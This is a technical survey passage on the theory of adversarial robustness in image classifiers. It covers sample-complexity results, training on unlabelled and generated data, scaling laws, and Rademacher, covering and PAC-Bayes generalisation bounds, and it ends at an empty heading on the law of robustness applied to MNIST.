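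Schmidt and colleagues prove that when τ is of order d^(−1/4), any linear learner in this model needs at least on the order of ε²d/log d examples. A linear classifier can only be robust for ε up to the order of τ, and when ε reaches that limit, this lower bound is again of order √d, up to a logarithmic factor.

A simple nonlinear step before classification removes the requirement. It replaces each coordinate with +1 if the coordinate is zero or more and with −1 otherwise. A perturbation smaller than 1 cannot move a coordinate across zero, so the step restores the original input exactly. The classifier built from one example therefore keeps its accuracy of 99.997% for every ε below 1. No comparable step works in the Gaussian model, where a shifted input looks like an ordinary one.

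The threshold works because its designer already knows that the inputs are binary, and that knowledge takes the place of training data. Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. They replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with fixed thresholds, and the network then needed far fewer examples to become robust. At ε = 0.1, this brought robustness close to the best published results without any other change to the network or its training. On CIFAR-10, the thresholds made no noticeable difference. Robustness on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

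### Does the gap appear in image data?

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and measured accuracy under PGD-20. For each subset and test attack strength, they took the best result across several attack strengths in training and, in some cases, several network sizes. Reaching a given robust accuracy always took many more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. This was clearest on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. Ordinary accuracy there levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

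On CIFAR-10, their wide residual network fitted the training set even under attack, but its robust test accuracy was 47%, about 50 points below its robust training accuracy. They suggest that the dataset may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. Some of this gap probably comes from robust overfitting, which early stopping would have reduced. The rest of the gap is still large, and extra images reduce it.

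The Gaussian theorem does not prove that photographs need more data, because it requires an algorithm to work for most possible values of θ*. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that less data may be enough if real images have less noise relative to their signal, or if the algorithm has useful knowledge about images built in, as convolutional layers already do.

Robust accuracy could also be low because the classes overlap once an attacker can perturb the images, in which case more data would not help. Bhagoji and colleagues give a way to measure this overlap. If an attacker can turn images from two different classes into the same input, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. Matching as many such pairs as possible gives a lower bound on the robust error of any classifier.

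They computed the limit for 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Under ℓ2 attacks, PGD-trained networks had clearly higher errors than the limit, and the difference grew with the size of the perturbation. Training on CIFAR-10 stopped converging at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, while reducing the best possible classifier to guessing would take a much larger attack there than on the other two datasets. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the classes were very well separated.

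This suggests that robust classifiers better than current ones exist, but a minimum error computed from a few thousand images can be far too low. In high dimensions, individual images are far apart even when their distributions are hard to tell apart under attack. In the Gaussian example with ε = 1, an attacker can move the two class means together, so no classifier does better than 50%. But an attacker can turn two individual examples into the same input only if they differ by at most 2 in every coordinate, and examples from opposite classes nearly always differ by more than 20 in some coordinate. The matching would therefore contain no pairs, giving a minimum error of zero.

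### When more data makes a robust model worse

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) proves that extra training data can worsen test performance. As data is added, performance improves steadily if the adversary is weak but gets worse if it is strong, except perhaps in a short initial stage. For adversaries of intermediate strength, the test loss can fall, rise and then fall again.

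A model with one weight shows how a strong adversary can cause this. Suppose the weight w must lie between −1 and 1 and the loss is −ywx. Adversarial training then sets the weight to +1 if the average of yᵢxᵢ is above ε, to −1 if it is below −ε, and to zero otherwise. Let the true mean of yx be 1, the standard deviation of the noise 2, and ε = 1.5. The expected weight is 0.30 after one example or four, 0.16 after sixteen, and below 0.01 after a hundred. With more data, the average is more likely to be close to 1, which is too small to survive the attack, so training sets the weight to zero more often.

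On unaltered inputs, a zero weight predicts worse than a positive one. Under attack at ε = 1.5, it is the right choice, because its expected loss is zero and any nonzero weight has a positive expected loss. In this example, more data therefore improves the robust risk but worsens the ordinary risk. This shows that more data can reduce clean accuracy when ε is large compared with the useful features, which does not contradict the finding that robustness needs more data.

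### Unlabelled data

The lower bound counts labelled examples, but labels are not what the learner lacks. In 2019, two groups independently showed that unlabelled data can fill the gap: Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*

The simplest method is self-training, in which a classifier trained on the labelled data assigns labels to the unlabelled data, and adversarial training then uses both. The Gaussian example shows why this works. One labelled example gives a classifier with 99.996% ordinary accuracy. If it labels nine new inputs, the chance of any mistake is about 0.04%. Averaging those nine inputs with their assigned labels then gives a robust accuracy of about 99%, the same as nine labelled examples would. The additional inputs reduce the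 noise in the weights, and the first classifier's ordinary accuracy is already high enough to label them.

Having some wrong labels does little damage in this model. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, the average signal would shrink by 20% and the learner would need somewhat more unlabelled inputs. The argument holds only if ordinary classification is easy and the unlabelled inputs resemble the labelled ones.

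Both conditions hold reasonably well for CIFAR-10. Its images came from a collection of 80 million small pictures, from which Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 more. After self-training, their network's robust accuracy was more than five points higher than that of the best earlier models. Uesato and colleagues gained about four points over the earlier best with images from the same collection. In a separate test, they used only 4,000 labelled images and treated other CIFAR-10 images as unlabelled. Adding the unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points, over 95% of the gain they would have brought with their true labels.

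### Generated images

Few datasets have such a large collection of similar images to draw on. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues trained generative models on the CIFAR-10 training set alone and added the generated images to the training data. They reached 66.10% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, about nine points above the previous best result without outside data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues raised this to 70.69% using 50 million images from a newer diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step.

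It isn't obvious why this should work, since the generator was trained only on the original training images. It would not work in the Gaussian model. Suppose someone fits a Gaussian to each class using four examples and then draws a million new examples from the fit. The new examples have the same average as the original four, so the averaging classifier's robust accuracy stays at 29%.

Real generators can help in two ways that this example excludes. A diffusion network's design may suit images better than the classifier's, letting it recover more of the true distribution from the same data. Or the new images may stop the classifier from memorising the old ones, which would reduce robust overfitting. Gowal and colleagues found that even unrealistic images drawn from a Gaussian distribution improved robustness, which fits the second explanation.

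The quality of the data also matters. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) sorted six million generated images by how easily a separate network could tell them from real ones, and divided them into ten equal groups. Eighteen-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 plus one of these groups differed by up to four percentage points in robust test accuracy, and the most realistic groups gave the best results. All the groups were the same size, so preventing memorisation cannot easily explain the difference.

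*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also uses the diffusion model's internal representations of images as a training signal. It reports consistent gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and finds that the representations and the generated images complement each other. This supports the idea that the diffusion model has learned something about images that adversarial training alone does not learn.

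### Scaling laws and their ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted formulas that predict robustness on CIFAR-10 from model size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. They found that earlier record models used more computation than their robustness required. By balancing these three factors better, they beat the previous best result with 20% less training computation. Their largest model reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack.

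Their formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%, however much data and computation go into training. In a small test, people shown images that had fooled the best model seemed to reach a similar limit. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute this to attacks that change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. If they are right, more data cannot recover the last ten points, because the threat model allows these attacks. The 90% figure is an extrapolation well beyond the measured range, so it is much less certain than the 74%.

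### Are the scores inflated?

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Rethinking RobustBench* that very large generated datasets make robustness look better than it is. They found that the generated images resemble the test images more closely than the original training images do, and that the test images with the closest matches benefited most. Training on only the most similar 1% of generated images could give robustness comparable to training on all of them. They call this an implicit information advantage, because the model in effect trains on near-copies of the test images. Pan and Yao cite the same concern as a reason to ban generated data from their benchmark.

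The measurements do not establish whether this is an error in the scores. A generator that has never seen the test set can come close to its images only by modelling the distribution well, so it should come just as close to other new images from that distribution. The number of images also matters, since the nearest of 50 million will usually be closer than the nearest of 50,000. In both cases the improvement would be real. The 1% result is different, because choosing images by their similarity to the test set uses information unavailable in a normal training run.

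Testing the models on a newly collected test set would help show whether the published scores are inflated. They would be if robust accuracy fell much more for models trained with generated images than for models trained without them. The result would still apply only to images from the same source, and a model that is robust on those could fail on other kinds of photographs.

A fast attack also saves more time on large datasets. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training with weight averaging took about 70 seconds for each pass over 49,000 images. At that speed, one pass over 50 million generated images would take the same small network about 20 hours, compared with about 5.5 hours using N-FGSM. A pass over 300 million would take five days with PGD and about 33 hours with N-FGSM. N-FGSM could therefore train on 3.6 times as many images as PGD in the same time.

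With a fixed amount of computation and a nearly unlimited supply of generated images, the additional data N-FGSM could process might make up for its weaker attack. The benchmark excludes generated images, so its results don't settle this. A test based on the scaling laws could give both methods the same total computation, train each on as many images as it can process, and compare them under AutoAttack.

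## Generalisation bounds from the complexity of the model class

The sample sizes in the Gaussian model hold for one kind of data. Bounds based on the complexity of a model class hold for any data distribution. They limit the robust generalisation gap of every model in the class at once, so they cover whichever model training returns, whatever attack it used. The usual measure is Rademacher complexity, which captures how well the functions in a class can match random signs. Toss a coin for each training example zᵢ to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1. The complexity of a class H on these examples is then

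Rad(H) = (1/n) · E [ max over f in H of Σᵢ σᵢ · f(zᵢ) ]

If H contains a single function, the signs average out and the complexity is zero. At the other extreme, if the functions in H can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the sample, the best function equals 1 exactly where the sign is positive. That is half the points on average, so the complexity is ½.

For a loss between 0 and 1, a standard theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that every model in the class satisfies

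R(θ) − Rₙ(θ) ≤ 2 · Rad(H) + 3 · √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, applied this theorem to adversarial training, as Khim and Loh did independently in the same year. The theorem applies unchanged because the largest loss over the threat model still lies between 0 and 1. H now contains the adversarial losses of all the models, and its complexity is called the adversarial Rademacher complexity.

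With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is only 0.018, so the bound is useful if the complexity is small. If the complexity is ½, the bound exceeds 1 and is vacuous, because the gap can never be larger than 1 for such a loss. Deep networks with unrestricted weights can fit random labels, so their complexity is close to ½. Useful bounds therefore have to limit the size of the weights.

### Linear classifiers under attack

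For a linear classifier, the complexity under attack follows from the worst-case margin, y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁. Suppose the weights have an ℓp norm of at most W, and define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1. If the loss changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of margin, the complexity of the losses is at most that amount times the complexity of the margins, so only the margins matter. With S = Σᵢ σᵢ, the sum inside the maximum is

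w · (Σᵢ σᵢyᵢxᵢ) − ε‖w‖₁ · S

The bound then takes three steps:

1. The maximum of the two parts together is at most the sum of their separate maxima. The first part gives the ordinary complexity, because σᵢyᵢ is as random as σᵢ.
2. The second part is at most ε|S| times the largest possible ‖w‖₁. That value is W·d^(1/q), which the classifier reaches when all its weights have the same size.
3. S has a variance of n, so |S| is at most √n on average.

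Dividing by n gives

Rad(under attack) ≤ Rad(ordinary) + εW · d^(1/q) / √n

No better proof could remove the extra term, because the complexity under attack has a lower bound of the same order. The maximum is over both w and −w, so the first part can always be made non-negative. Whenever S is negative, the maximum is therefore at least εW·d^(1/q)·|S|, and averaging over the signs gives the lower bound. Yin and colleagues also prove that the complexity under attack is always at least as large as the ordinary complexity.

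For CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072, n = 50,000) with ε = 8/255 and W = 1, the extra term is 0.0314 × 55.4 / 223.6, or about 0.008, when p = 2. When p = 1, d^(1/q) equals 1 and the term is about 0.00014.

Yin and colleagues emphasise that the extra term grows with the dimension, whereas the ordinary complexity has no explicit dependence on it. For images, though, the ordinary complexity also grows with the dimension, because images with more pixels typically have a greater Euclidean length. With p = 2, it is at most W times that typical length, divided by √n. If pixel values have a root-mean-square of about 0.5, the length is 0.5 × √3,072 = 27.7, and the ordinary complexity is up to 0.124. The attack adds 0.008, or about 6%, and this proportion is the same at any resolution.

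They tested the effect of dimension on MNIST by changing the resolution while keeping each image's Euclidean length fixed. To enlarge an image, they replaced each pixel with four pixels of half the value. Each enlargement leaves the ordinary bound unchanged but doubles the extra term, because an attack of the same ε is twice as strong relative to each pixel. In linear classifiers trained on 1,000 images, the robust generalisation gap grew as the number of pixels increased from 196 to 784 to 3,136, which is consistent with the theory.

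An increase of 6% cannot explain the large gaps measured on CIFAR-10. But the attack can also act indirectly. A classifier that has to keep a given margin after losing ε‖w‖₁ may need larger weights and therefore a larger W, which multiplies both terms.

### What the bound implies about sparse weights

For the same W, the extra term is 55 times smaller for p = 1 than for p = 2. This does not show that limiting the ℓ1 norm is better, because the two limits allow very different classifiers. A classifier with 3,072 equal weights and a Euclidean length of 1 has an ℓ1 norm of 55.4. An ℓ1 limit would have to rise to W = 55.4 to include it, and the extra term would again be 0.008.

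The ℓ1 limit helps if a sparse classifier, one with few nonzero weights, works well. With 30 equal nonzero weights and a Euclidean length of 1, the ℓ1 norm is √30, or about 5.5, and the extra term falls to 0.0008. In the Gaussian example where each class mean has the same value in every coordinate, the useful information is spread evenly, so a sparse classifier would discard most of it.

Yin and colleagues found that an ℓ1 penalty reduced the robust generalisation gap of linear classifiers and a four-layer network on MNIST. A smaller gap does not guarantee higher robust accuracy, and in Rice and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, an ℓ1 penalty did worse than early stopping.

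With several classes, the guarantee is weak even for linear classifiers. The multi-class bound from Yin and colleagues counts a training example as an error unless its worst-case margin exceeds a chosen threshold γ. For ten classes of equal size, p = 2, W = γ = 1 and the image length above, the bound's attack term is 0.49 and its data term is about 7.8. The bound can fall below 1 only if γ is more than eight times W.

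### Why the maximum blocks the usual proof for networks

Proofs for ordinary deep networks proceed layer by layer. Once the first few layers have been handled, their outputs on the training set are a fixed set of points, and the next layer is a simple function of those points. The complexity of a network with l layers can then be derived from that of a network with l − 1 layers.

Under attack, the collection is no longer fixed, because the worst perturbation depends on all the layers, including the last. Take the network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x with w₁ = 1 and the label +1. The attacker lowers the input to x − ε if w₂ = 1 and raises it to x + ε if w₂ = −1, so changing the last layer changes the input to the first. A perturbation that is worst for the first l − 1 layers may therefore be harmless to the full network, and the step from l − 1 to l layers fails.

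A lower bound is easier to prove. Yin and colleagues consider networks in which the layers' spectral norms multiply to at most r. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. If x̄ is the root-mean-square length of the training inputs, the complexity under attack is at least of order

r · ( x̄ + ε√d ) / √n

This has the same two parts as the linear case with p = 2, and for CIFAR-10 they again differ by a factor of about 16.

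### Surrogate losses and shallow networks

Some early bounds replaced the adversarial loss with a surrogate loss that doesn't contain the maximum. Khim and Loh used a tree transform. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues used a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the attacker's problem with an easier one whose solution is at least as damaging. If the absolute values of the first layer's weights sum to at most b₁, the attack term in their bound is of order ε·b₁·b₂/(γ√n), where b₂ limits the size of the second layer. Apart from their effect on the norms, width and input dimension enter the whole bound only through logarithms.

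Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* that bounds on a surrogate loss cannot limit the robust generalisation gap. Such a bound still limits the robust risk if the surrogate is always at least as large as the adversarial loss. The limit is then the surrogate training error plus a complexity term, and it is loose if the relaxation is loose. The loss under FGSM, a later surrogate, can be smaller than the adversarial loss, so a bound on it does not limit the loss under stronger attacks.

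The constants in the relaxation bound are large. For the CIFAR-10 figures above, with all norms and γ equal to 1 and a hidden layer no wider than the input, the data term is about 2,000 and the attack term is 0.0003.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, kept the exact adversarial loss and limited themselves to one hidden layer. They used coverings, which approximate a continuous range of weights by a finite grid. They covered the possible hidden weights and output weights separately, then bounded the complexity of the class through the networks on the grid. For k hidden units and inputs of length at most B, Xiao and colleagues give the resulting bound as being of order

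(B + ε) · √(kd · log n) · M₁M₂ / √n

where M₁ and M₂ limit the norms of the two layers.

### Comparing deep networks at a shared input

To extend coverings to deep networks, Xiao and colleagues had to show that two networks with similar weights have similar adversarial losses, even if their worst inputs are far apart. Let a be the worst input for the first network and a′ the worst for the second, and suppose the first has the larger adversarial loss. The second network's loss at a cannot exceed its loss at a′, so

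loss₁(a) − loss₂(a′) ≤ loss₁(a) − loss₂(a)

The right-hand side compares both networks at the same input, which Xiao and colleagues call the intermediate adversarial example. Ordinary arguments apply at this input. The argument does not require a formula for the worst perturbation.

For example, take x = 1, ε = 0.1, the label +1, and two linear classifiers with weights 0.5 and −0.5. Their worst inputs are 0.9 and 1.1 respectively, giving worst-case margins of 0.45 and −0.55, which differ by 1.0. The second classifier has the larger adversarial loss, so the shared input is its worst input, 1.1, where the ordinary margins differ by 1.1. At 0.9 they differ by only 0.9, so the inequality would fail with that input.

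A slightly finer grid over the weights therefore also covers the adversarial losses. For one weight between −1 and 1 and inputs of size up to 1, an ordinary grid with a precision of 0.01 needs 100 points, while one that covers the adversarial losses with ε = 0.03 needs 103.

For a network with l layers, the logarithm of the number of grid points grows with the number of weights. Let k be the largest number of units in any layer, counting the input as a layer, and let M₁ to M_l limit the layers' Frobenius norms, which are the square roots of their summed squared weights. For ℓ2 attacks, the complexity is then at most of order

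(B + ε) · k · √(l · log l) · M₁M₂⋯M_l / √n

For ℓ∞ attacks, B becomes the largest pixel value and the bound gains a factor of √d. With pixel values up to 1 and ε = 8/255, the factor B + ε is 1.031, so the attack raises this bound by about 3%.

For two-layer networks, the new bound improves on that of Awasthi and colleagues by a factor of √(log n). Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (B + ε)·M₁M₂⋯M_l/√n for some activation function and dataset. The upper bound has an additional factor of k·√(l·log l), and it is unknown how much of this factor is necessary. They quote an ordinary bound that grows with √l but not with width, so at least part of the difference between ordinary and robust bounds may come from the method of proof.

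The full formula gives very large values for an ordinary-sized network. For example, a binary classifier might have 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and a Frobenius norm of 1 in every layer. With 50,000 images and ε = 8/255, the bound on its complexity is about 18,000.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to models with random weights. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a distribution over weights, called the prior. After training, the weights follow a second distribution, often the trained weights w plus Gaussian noise. The bound on the generalisation gap grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of this second distribution from the prior. If the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero and both distributions have standard deviation s in every coordinate, the divergence is ‖w‖²/(2s²).

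More noise in the weights makes the bound smaller, but too much changes the model's predictions. A proof must show that the noise cannot change any margin by more than a fraction of γ before the result can become a bound for a network with fixed weights. The maximum over perturbations also complicates this step, because noise in the weights changes which perturbation is worst. In 2018, Farnia, Zhang and Tse dealt with this by assuming that the input gradient always has norm at least κ, for some positive κ. Their bound for FGSM contains ε/κ and becomes infinite as κ approaches zero.

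Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, removed that assumption by comparing worst-case margins at a shared input. For ℓ2 attacks and a network with l layers of at most k units, their bound on the gap is of order

(B + ε) · l · √( k · log(lk) · Φ / (γ²n) )

apart from a small term for the confidence level. Φ is the product of the squared spectral norms, multiplied by the sum over layers of ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖₂², where ‖Wᵢ‖_F is a layer's Frobenius norm and ‖Wᵢ‖₂ its spectral norm. Setting ε = 0 gives back the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound. The proof extends to residual networks and to threat models that are not ℓp balls, as long as the perturbed inputs have bounded length.

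The table compares how the bounds grow. Every bound in it also contains the norms of the weights.

| Bound | Models and loss | Depth | Width | Input dimension | Attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, exact | Linear, adversarial loss | – | – | d^(1/q) in the attack term | Separate term in ε |
| Yin and colleagues, surrogate | One hidden layer, relaxed loss | – | Logarithmic | Logarithmic | Separate term in ε |
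| Awasthi and colleagues | One hidden layer, adversarial loss | – | √k | √d | B + ε |
| Xiao and colleagues, covering | Any depth, adversarial loss | √(l·log l) | k, including the input layer | Through k, and a further √d for ℓ∞ | B + ε |
| Xiao and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | Any depth, adversarial margin error | About l^1.5 | Between √k and k | √d for ℓ∞ | B + ε |

The norms can matter far more than these factors. In a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights that stretches every direction equally, the Frobenius norm is 31.6 times the spectral norm. Over 19 such layers, the products of the two norms differ by a factor of about 10²⁸. The covering bound uses Frobenius norms, so it can be the looser of the two deep bounds despite its milder dependence on depth.

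### How large the bounds are in practice

Xiao and colleagues calculated the PAC-Bayes bound for adversarially trained VGG networks, a family of convolutional image classifiers, and compared it with the robust generalisation gap they measured:

| Dataset | Bound | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.23 × 10⁴ | 9.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ | 51.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.66 × 10¹³ | 78.82% |

All three bounds are vacuous. Since the bound shrinks as 1/√n, bringing the CIFAR-10 value below 1 would take about 4 × 10²¹ times as many images if the network's norms and margins stayed the same. The bounds rank the datasets correctly but track the size of the gap poorly. From MNIST to CIFAR-10, the bound grows by a factor of nearly two million, while the gap grows by a factor of five.

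Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that ordinary bounds of this type are also far too large. Earlier robust bounds contained extra terms that might have explained why robustness generalises poorly. Xiao and colleagues prove their bound without those terms. Despite the bound's size, they therefore attribute the gap mainly to the larger weight norms, relative to the margins, that adversarial training produces.

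The study of covering bounds tested this on 88 VGG networks. Xiao and colleagues divided the product of each network's weight norms by its margin on the training set, and adversarial training consistently gave the larger ratio. For one 19-layer network on CIFAR-10, they measured four gaps:

| Training | Gap on unaltered images | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.45% | 0% |
| Adversarial, PGD-20 | 26.34% | 58.90% |

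The zero means that the ordinary network failed on every attacked image in both the training and test data. On unaltered images, the network with the larger ratio also has the larger gap, which supports the explanation based on norms.

It is harder to explain why the adversarially trained network's generalisation gap more than doubles under attack, since its weights are the same in both measurements. Xiao and colleagues attribute the increase to the factors in their bound that do not depend on training, including ε. The change from B to B + ε accounts for only about 3%, and the width factor may be an artefact of the proof. Smaller margins under attack could explain more of the increase, but Xiao and colleagues did not separate this effect from the others.

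Changing the norms directly gives better evidence than comparing trained networks. When they increased weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each update, norms fell and generalisation improved, but the networks fitted the training data less well. Robust accuracy was best at a weight decay of 0.0005, a common setting, and training failed completely at 0.01. They hypothesise that networks with small weights cannot fit adversarial examples, so training has to move towards large weights that generalise poorly, but they say this needs larger experiments.

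### What the training attack changes

The bounds on the exact adversarial loss do not depend on the attack used in training. Two networks with the same norms and worst-case margins get the same bound, even if one was trained with FGSM and the other with PGD. The bounds from Farnia and colleagues have different constants for different attacks, but each bound limits the loss under its specific attack, not the robust risk.

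Training with an attack that takes less computation can therefore affect the bound only through the resulting weights and margins. To test whether it does, researchers could train one network with a one-step attack and another with a multi-step attack until both reach the same empirical robust risk, then compare their ratios of weight norm to margin. They would have to measure both networks' margins with a strong attack, because after catastrophic overfitting, margins measured with FGSM would make the bound look much smaller than it is.

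### Bounds below 1

Some PAC-Bayes bounds for attacked models are non-vacuous, but they apply to other kinds of models or use weaker definitions of risk. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard et al., 2021) studies majority votes, in which many classifiers vote on each input. It defines the risk through averages over perturbations, and its training method minimises the bound directly. The paper reports non-vacuous bounds and good protection against attacks.

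A risk averaged over perturbations can be far below the robust risk. For example, if a linear classifier has 3,072 equal weights, random noise of ±ε in each pixel typically shifts its score by about 1/55 as much as the worst perturbation. A bound on the average is therefore most informative when a strong attack generates the perturbations. Mustafa and colleagues published another non-vacuous bound in 2023, for stochastic networks, whose weights are random. Neither result gives a bound below 1 for the worst-case error of a standard deep network with fixed weights.

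Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, take a different approach and calculate a bound for a particular training run. Their certificates concern changes to the training set, not to the inputs of a finished model, and the resulting bound limits the ordinary generalisation gap. It is a stability bound in which a computer program does the work of the usual assumptions about smoothness:

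1. The program follows an interval for every weight through every update. The final intervals contain the weights that training would produce on any dataset differing from the real one in at most j examples.
2. From these intervals, it calculates the range of possible losses on a test example. The width of the range limits how much replacing training examples can change the loss.
3. The real dataset might happen to be unusually stable, so the method also considers other datasets. It multiplies the instability of a dataset that differs in j examples by e^(−βj) and takes the largest result, B*.

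With probability at least 1 − δ over the observed training set, the gap averaged over training sets is then at most

B* · exp( β·√( (n/2)·log(1/δ) ) + nβ²/8 )

With their default of β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for every n.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the method on a synthetic problem, small image classifiers, and classification layers trained on top of language models such as Llama-3.2-1B. They report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than other bounds with a valid proof. But the intervals are wider than necessary, and the bounds loosen as networks get deeper or train longer.

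Extending the method to adversarial training looks possible in principle, because it does not need a smooth loss, so the kinks that weaken other stability proofs would not invalidate it. But the intervals would also have to track the attack's steps. If the interval for one coordinate of the input gradient includes zero, a sign step could go in either direction, and the uncertainty about that pixel carries over into the next weight update. PGD-10 would add ten such steps to every update and FGSM only one, so single-step training would probably be easier to certify.

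## Model size: expressive power and the law of robustness

The complexity bounds get looser as networks get wider, yet larger networks tend to be more robust in practice. Two theoretical results suggest that robustness may require a large network. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studies how large a network must be to have a low robust error on new data. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) presents the law of robustness, which concerns how smooth a function can be if it closely fits noisy training labels. The law does not cover performance on new data.

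### Robust training error needs only moderate size

Li and colleagues assume two classes that are 2ε-separated, meaning that inputs from different classes are at least 2ε apart. A classifier that assigns each input to the nearer class is then perfectly robust for any attack radius below ε. The open question is how large a network must be to compute this classifier.

About Nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to reach zero robust training error on N examples in d dimensions when the attack radius is below ε/2. Some datasets need at least on the order of √(Nd) parameters. For a training set the size of MNIST (N = 60,000, d = 784), Nd is about 47 million and √(Nd) is about 6,900.

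### Robust test error can need exponential size

Some separated classes need exponentially large networks even for ordinary accuracy, which does not match experience with real data. Li and colleagues therefore consider an easier case, in which a flat hyperplane separates the classes:

1. Let each of the first d − 1 coordinates take K = 1/(2ε) evenly spaced values. This gives a grid of K^(d−1) points, all at least 2ε apart.
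2. Label every grid point +1 or −1 in any pattern. Set its last coordinate a hair above ½ for +1 and a hair below ½ for −1.
3. An ordinary classifier only has to check whether the last coordinate is above ½. But an attacker can move that coordinate to exactly ½, where it carries no information, so a robust classifier must know the label of each grid point.

With ε = 0.1 and d = 2, the grid has five points and 32 possible labellings. With d = 11, it has almost ten million points.

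The proof then uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. If networks with M parameters can robustly classify every pattern on the grid, one larger network of order M³ can reproduce all of them, and its VC dimension is at least K^(d−1). Allowing errors on 10% of the grid points only lowers this bound to 0.05·K^(d−1). The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows at most roughly as the square of its size, here M⁶, so M must be at least of order K^((d−1)/6). For ε = 0.1 and d = 784, that is about 10⁹¹.

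Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. For data on a k-dimensional surface, Li and colleagues prove that a model size roughly exponential in k is enough, and that some datasets need a size of at least order (2ε√(d/k))^(−k/2). They cite evidence that about ten dimensions suffice to describe MNIST. With k = 10, d = 784 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is 0.06 parameters, which is no restriction. At ε = 0.01 it is about 5,700.

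Li and colleagues conjecture that low robust test accuracy comes from the limited expressive power of networks rather than from the training algorithms. Their construction is weak evidence for this, because it is as hard to learn as it is to represent. The label of one grid point can't be used to predict the next, so a learner would have to see most of the grid, and a larger network would not help. The experiments with extra data also count against the conjecture. Extra images made the wide residual network of Xiao and colleagues more robust without changing its size, so it could already represent a more robust classifier than the one it learned from the original data.

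*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) claims that a network trained to minimise its ordinary training error may have low robust accuracy if perturbed data is harder to fit than clean data. The network may learn the simple features first and ignore the complex robust ones.

### The law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the most its output can change per unit of distance between inputs:

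Lip(f) = max over x ≠ x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖

A perturbation of Euclidean length r can therefore change the output by at most r·Lip(f). Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the labels, which lie between −1 and 1, and suppose that f has a mean squared training error of at most σ² − Δ. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability, every such function in a class with p parameters satisfies

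Lip(f) ≥ C · (Δ/σ) · √(nd/p)

where C stands for constants and logarithmic factors. Fitting n labels ordinarily takes about n parameters. Fitting them with a bounded Lipschitz constant takes about nd.

The law rests on three assumptions:

- **Isoperimetry.** Smooth functions of the input stay close to their mean. Precisely, a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property when scaled to a length of about 1, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.
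- **Label noise.** The variance σ² is above zero. Without noise, the class might contain a smooth function that fits perfectly with few parameters.
- **Bounded weights.** The weights grow at most polynomially with n and d, and a small change in the weights changes the outputs only slightly.

Bubeck and Sellke show that the law can fail for three-layer networks with unrestricted weights. But Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, credits a July 2026 preprint with proving the law for two-layer networks with arbitrary weights and piecewise-linear activations, up to one logarithmic factor.

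The idea of the proof is easiest to see for random labels of +1 and −1 and an exact fit:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. Its outputs cluster around their mean, so it cannot often equal +1 and also often equal −1. One of the two values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. Both labels occur often in the data, so the function fits all n examples with a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²).
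3. Among M functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most M·exp(−nd/L²).
4. Because the weights are bounded, a finite grid of functions can stand in for the whole class, with log M of order p. If nd/L² is well above p, almost certainly none of them fits, so L must be at least of order √(nd/p).

For an approximate fit, Bubeck and Sellke show that if the error is below σ², the function's outputs must correlate with the noise. They then bound that correlation in the same way.

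### The law applied to MNIST

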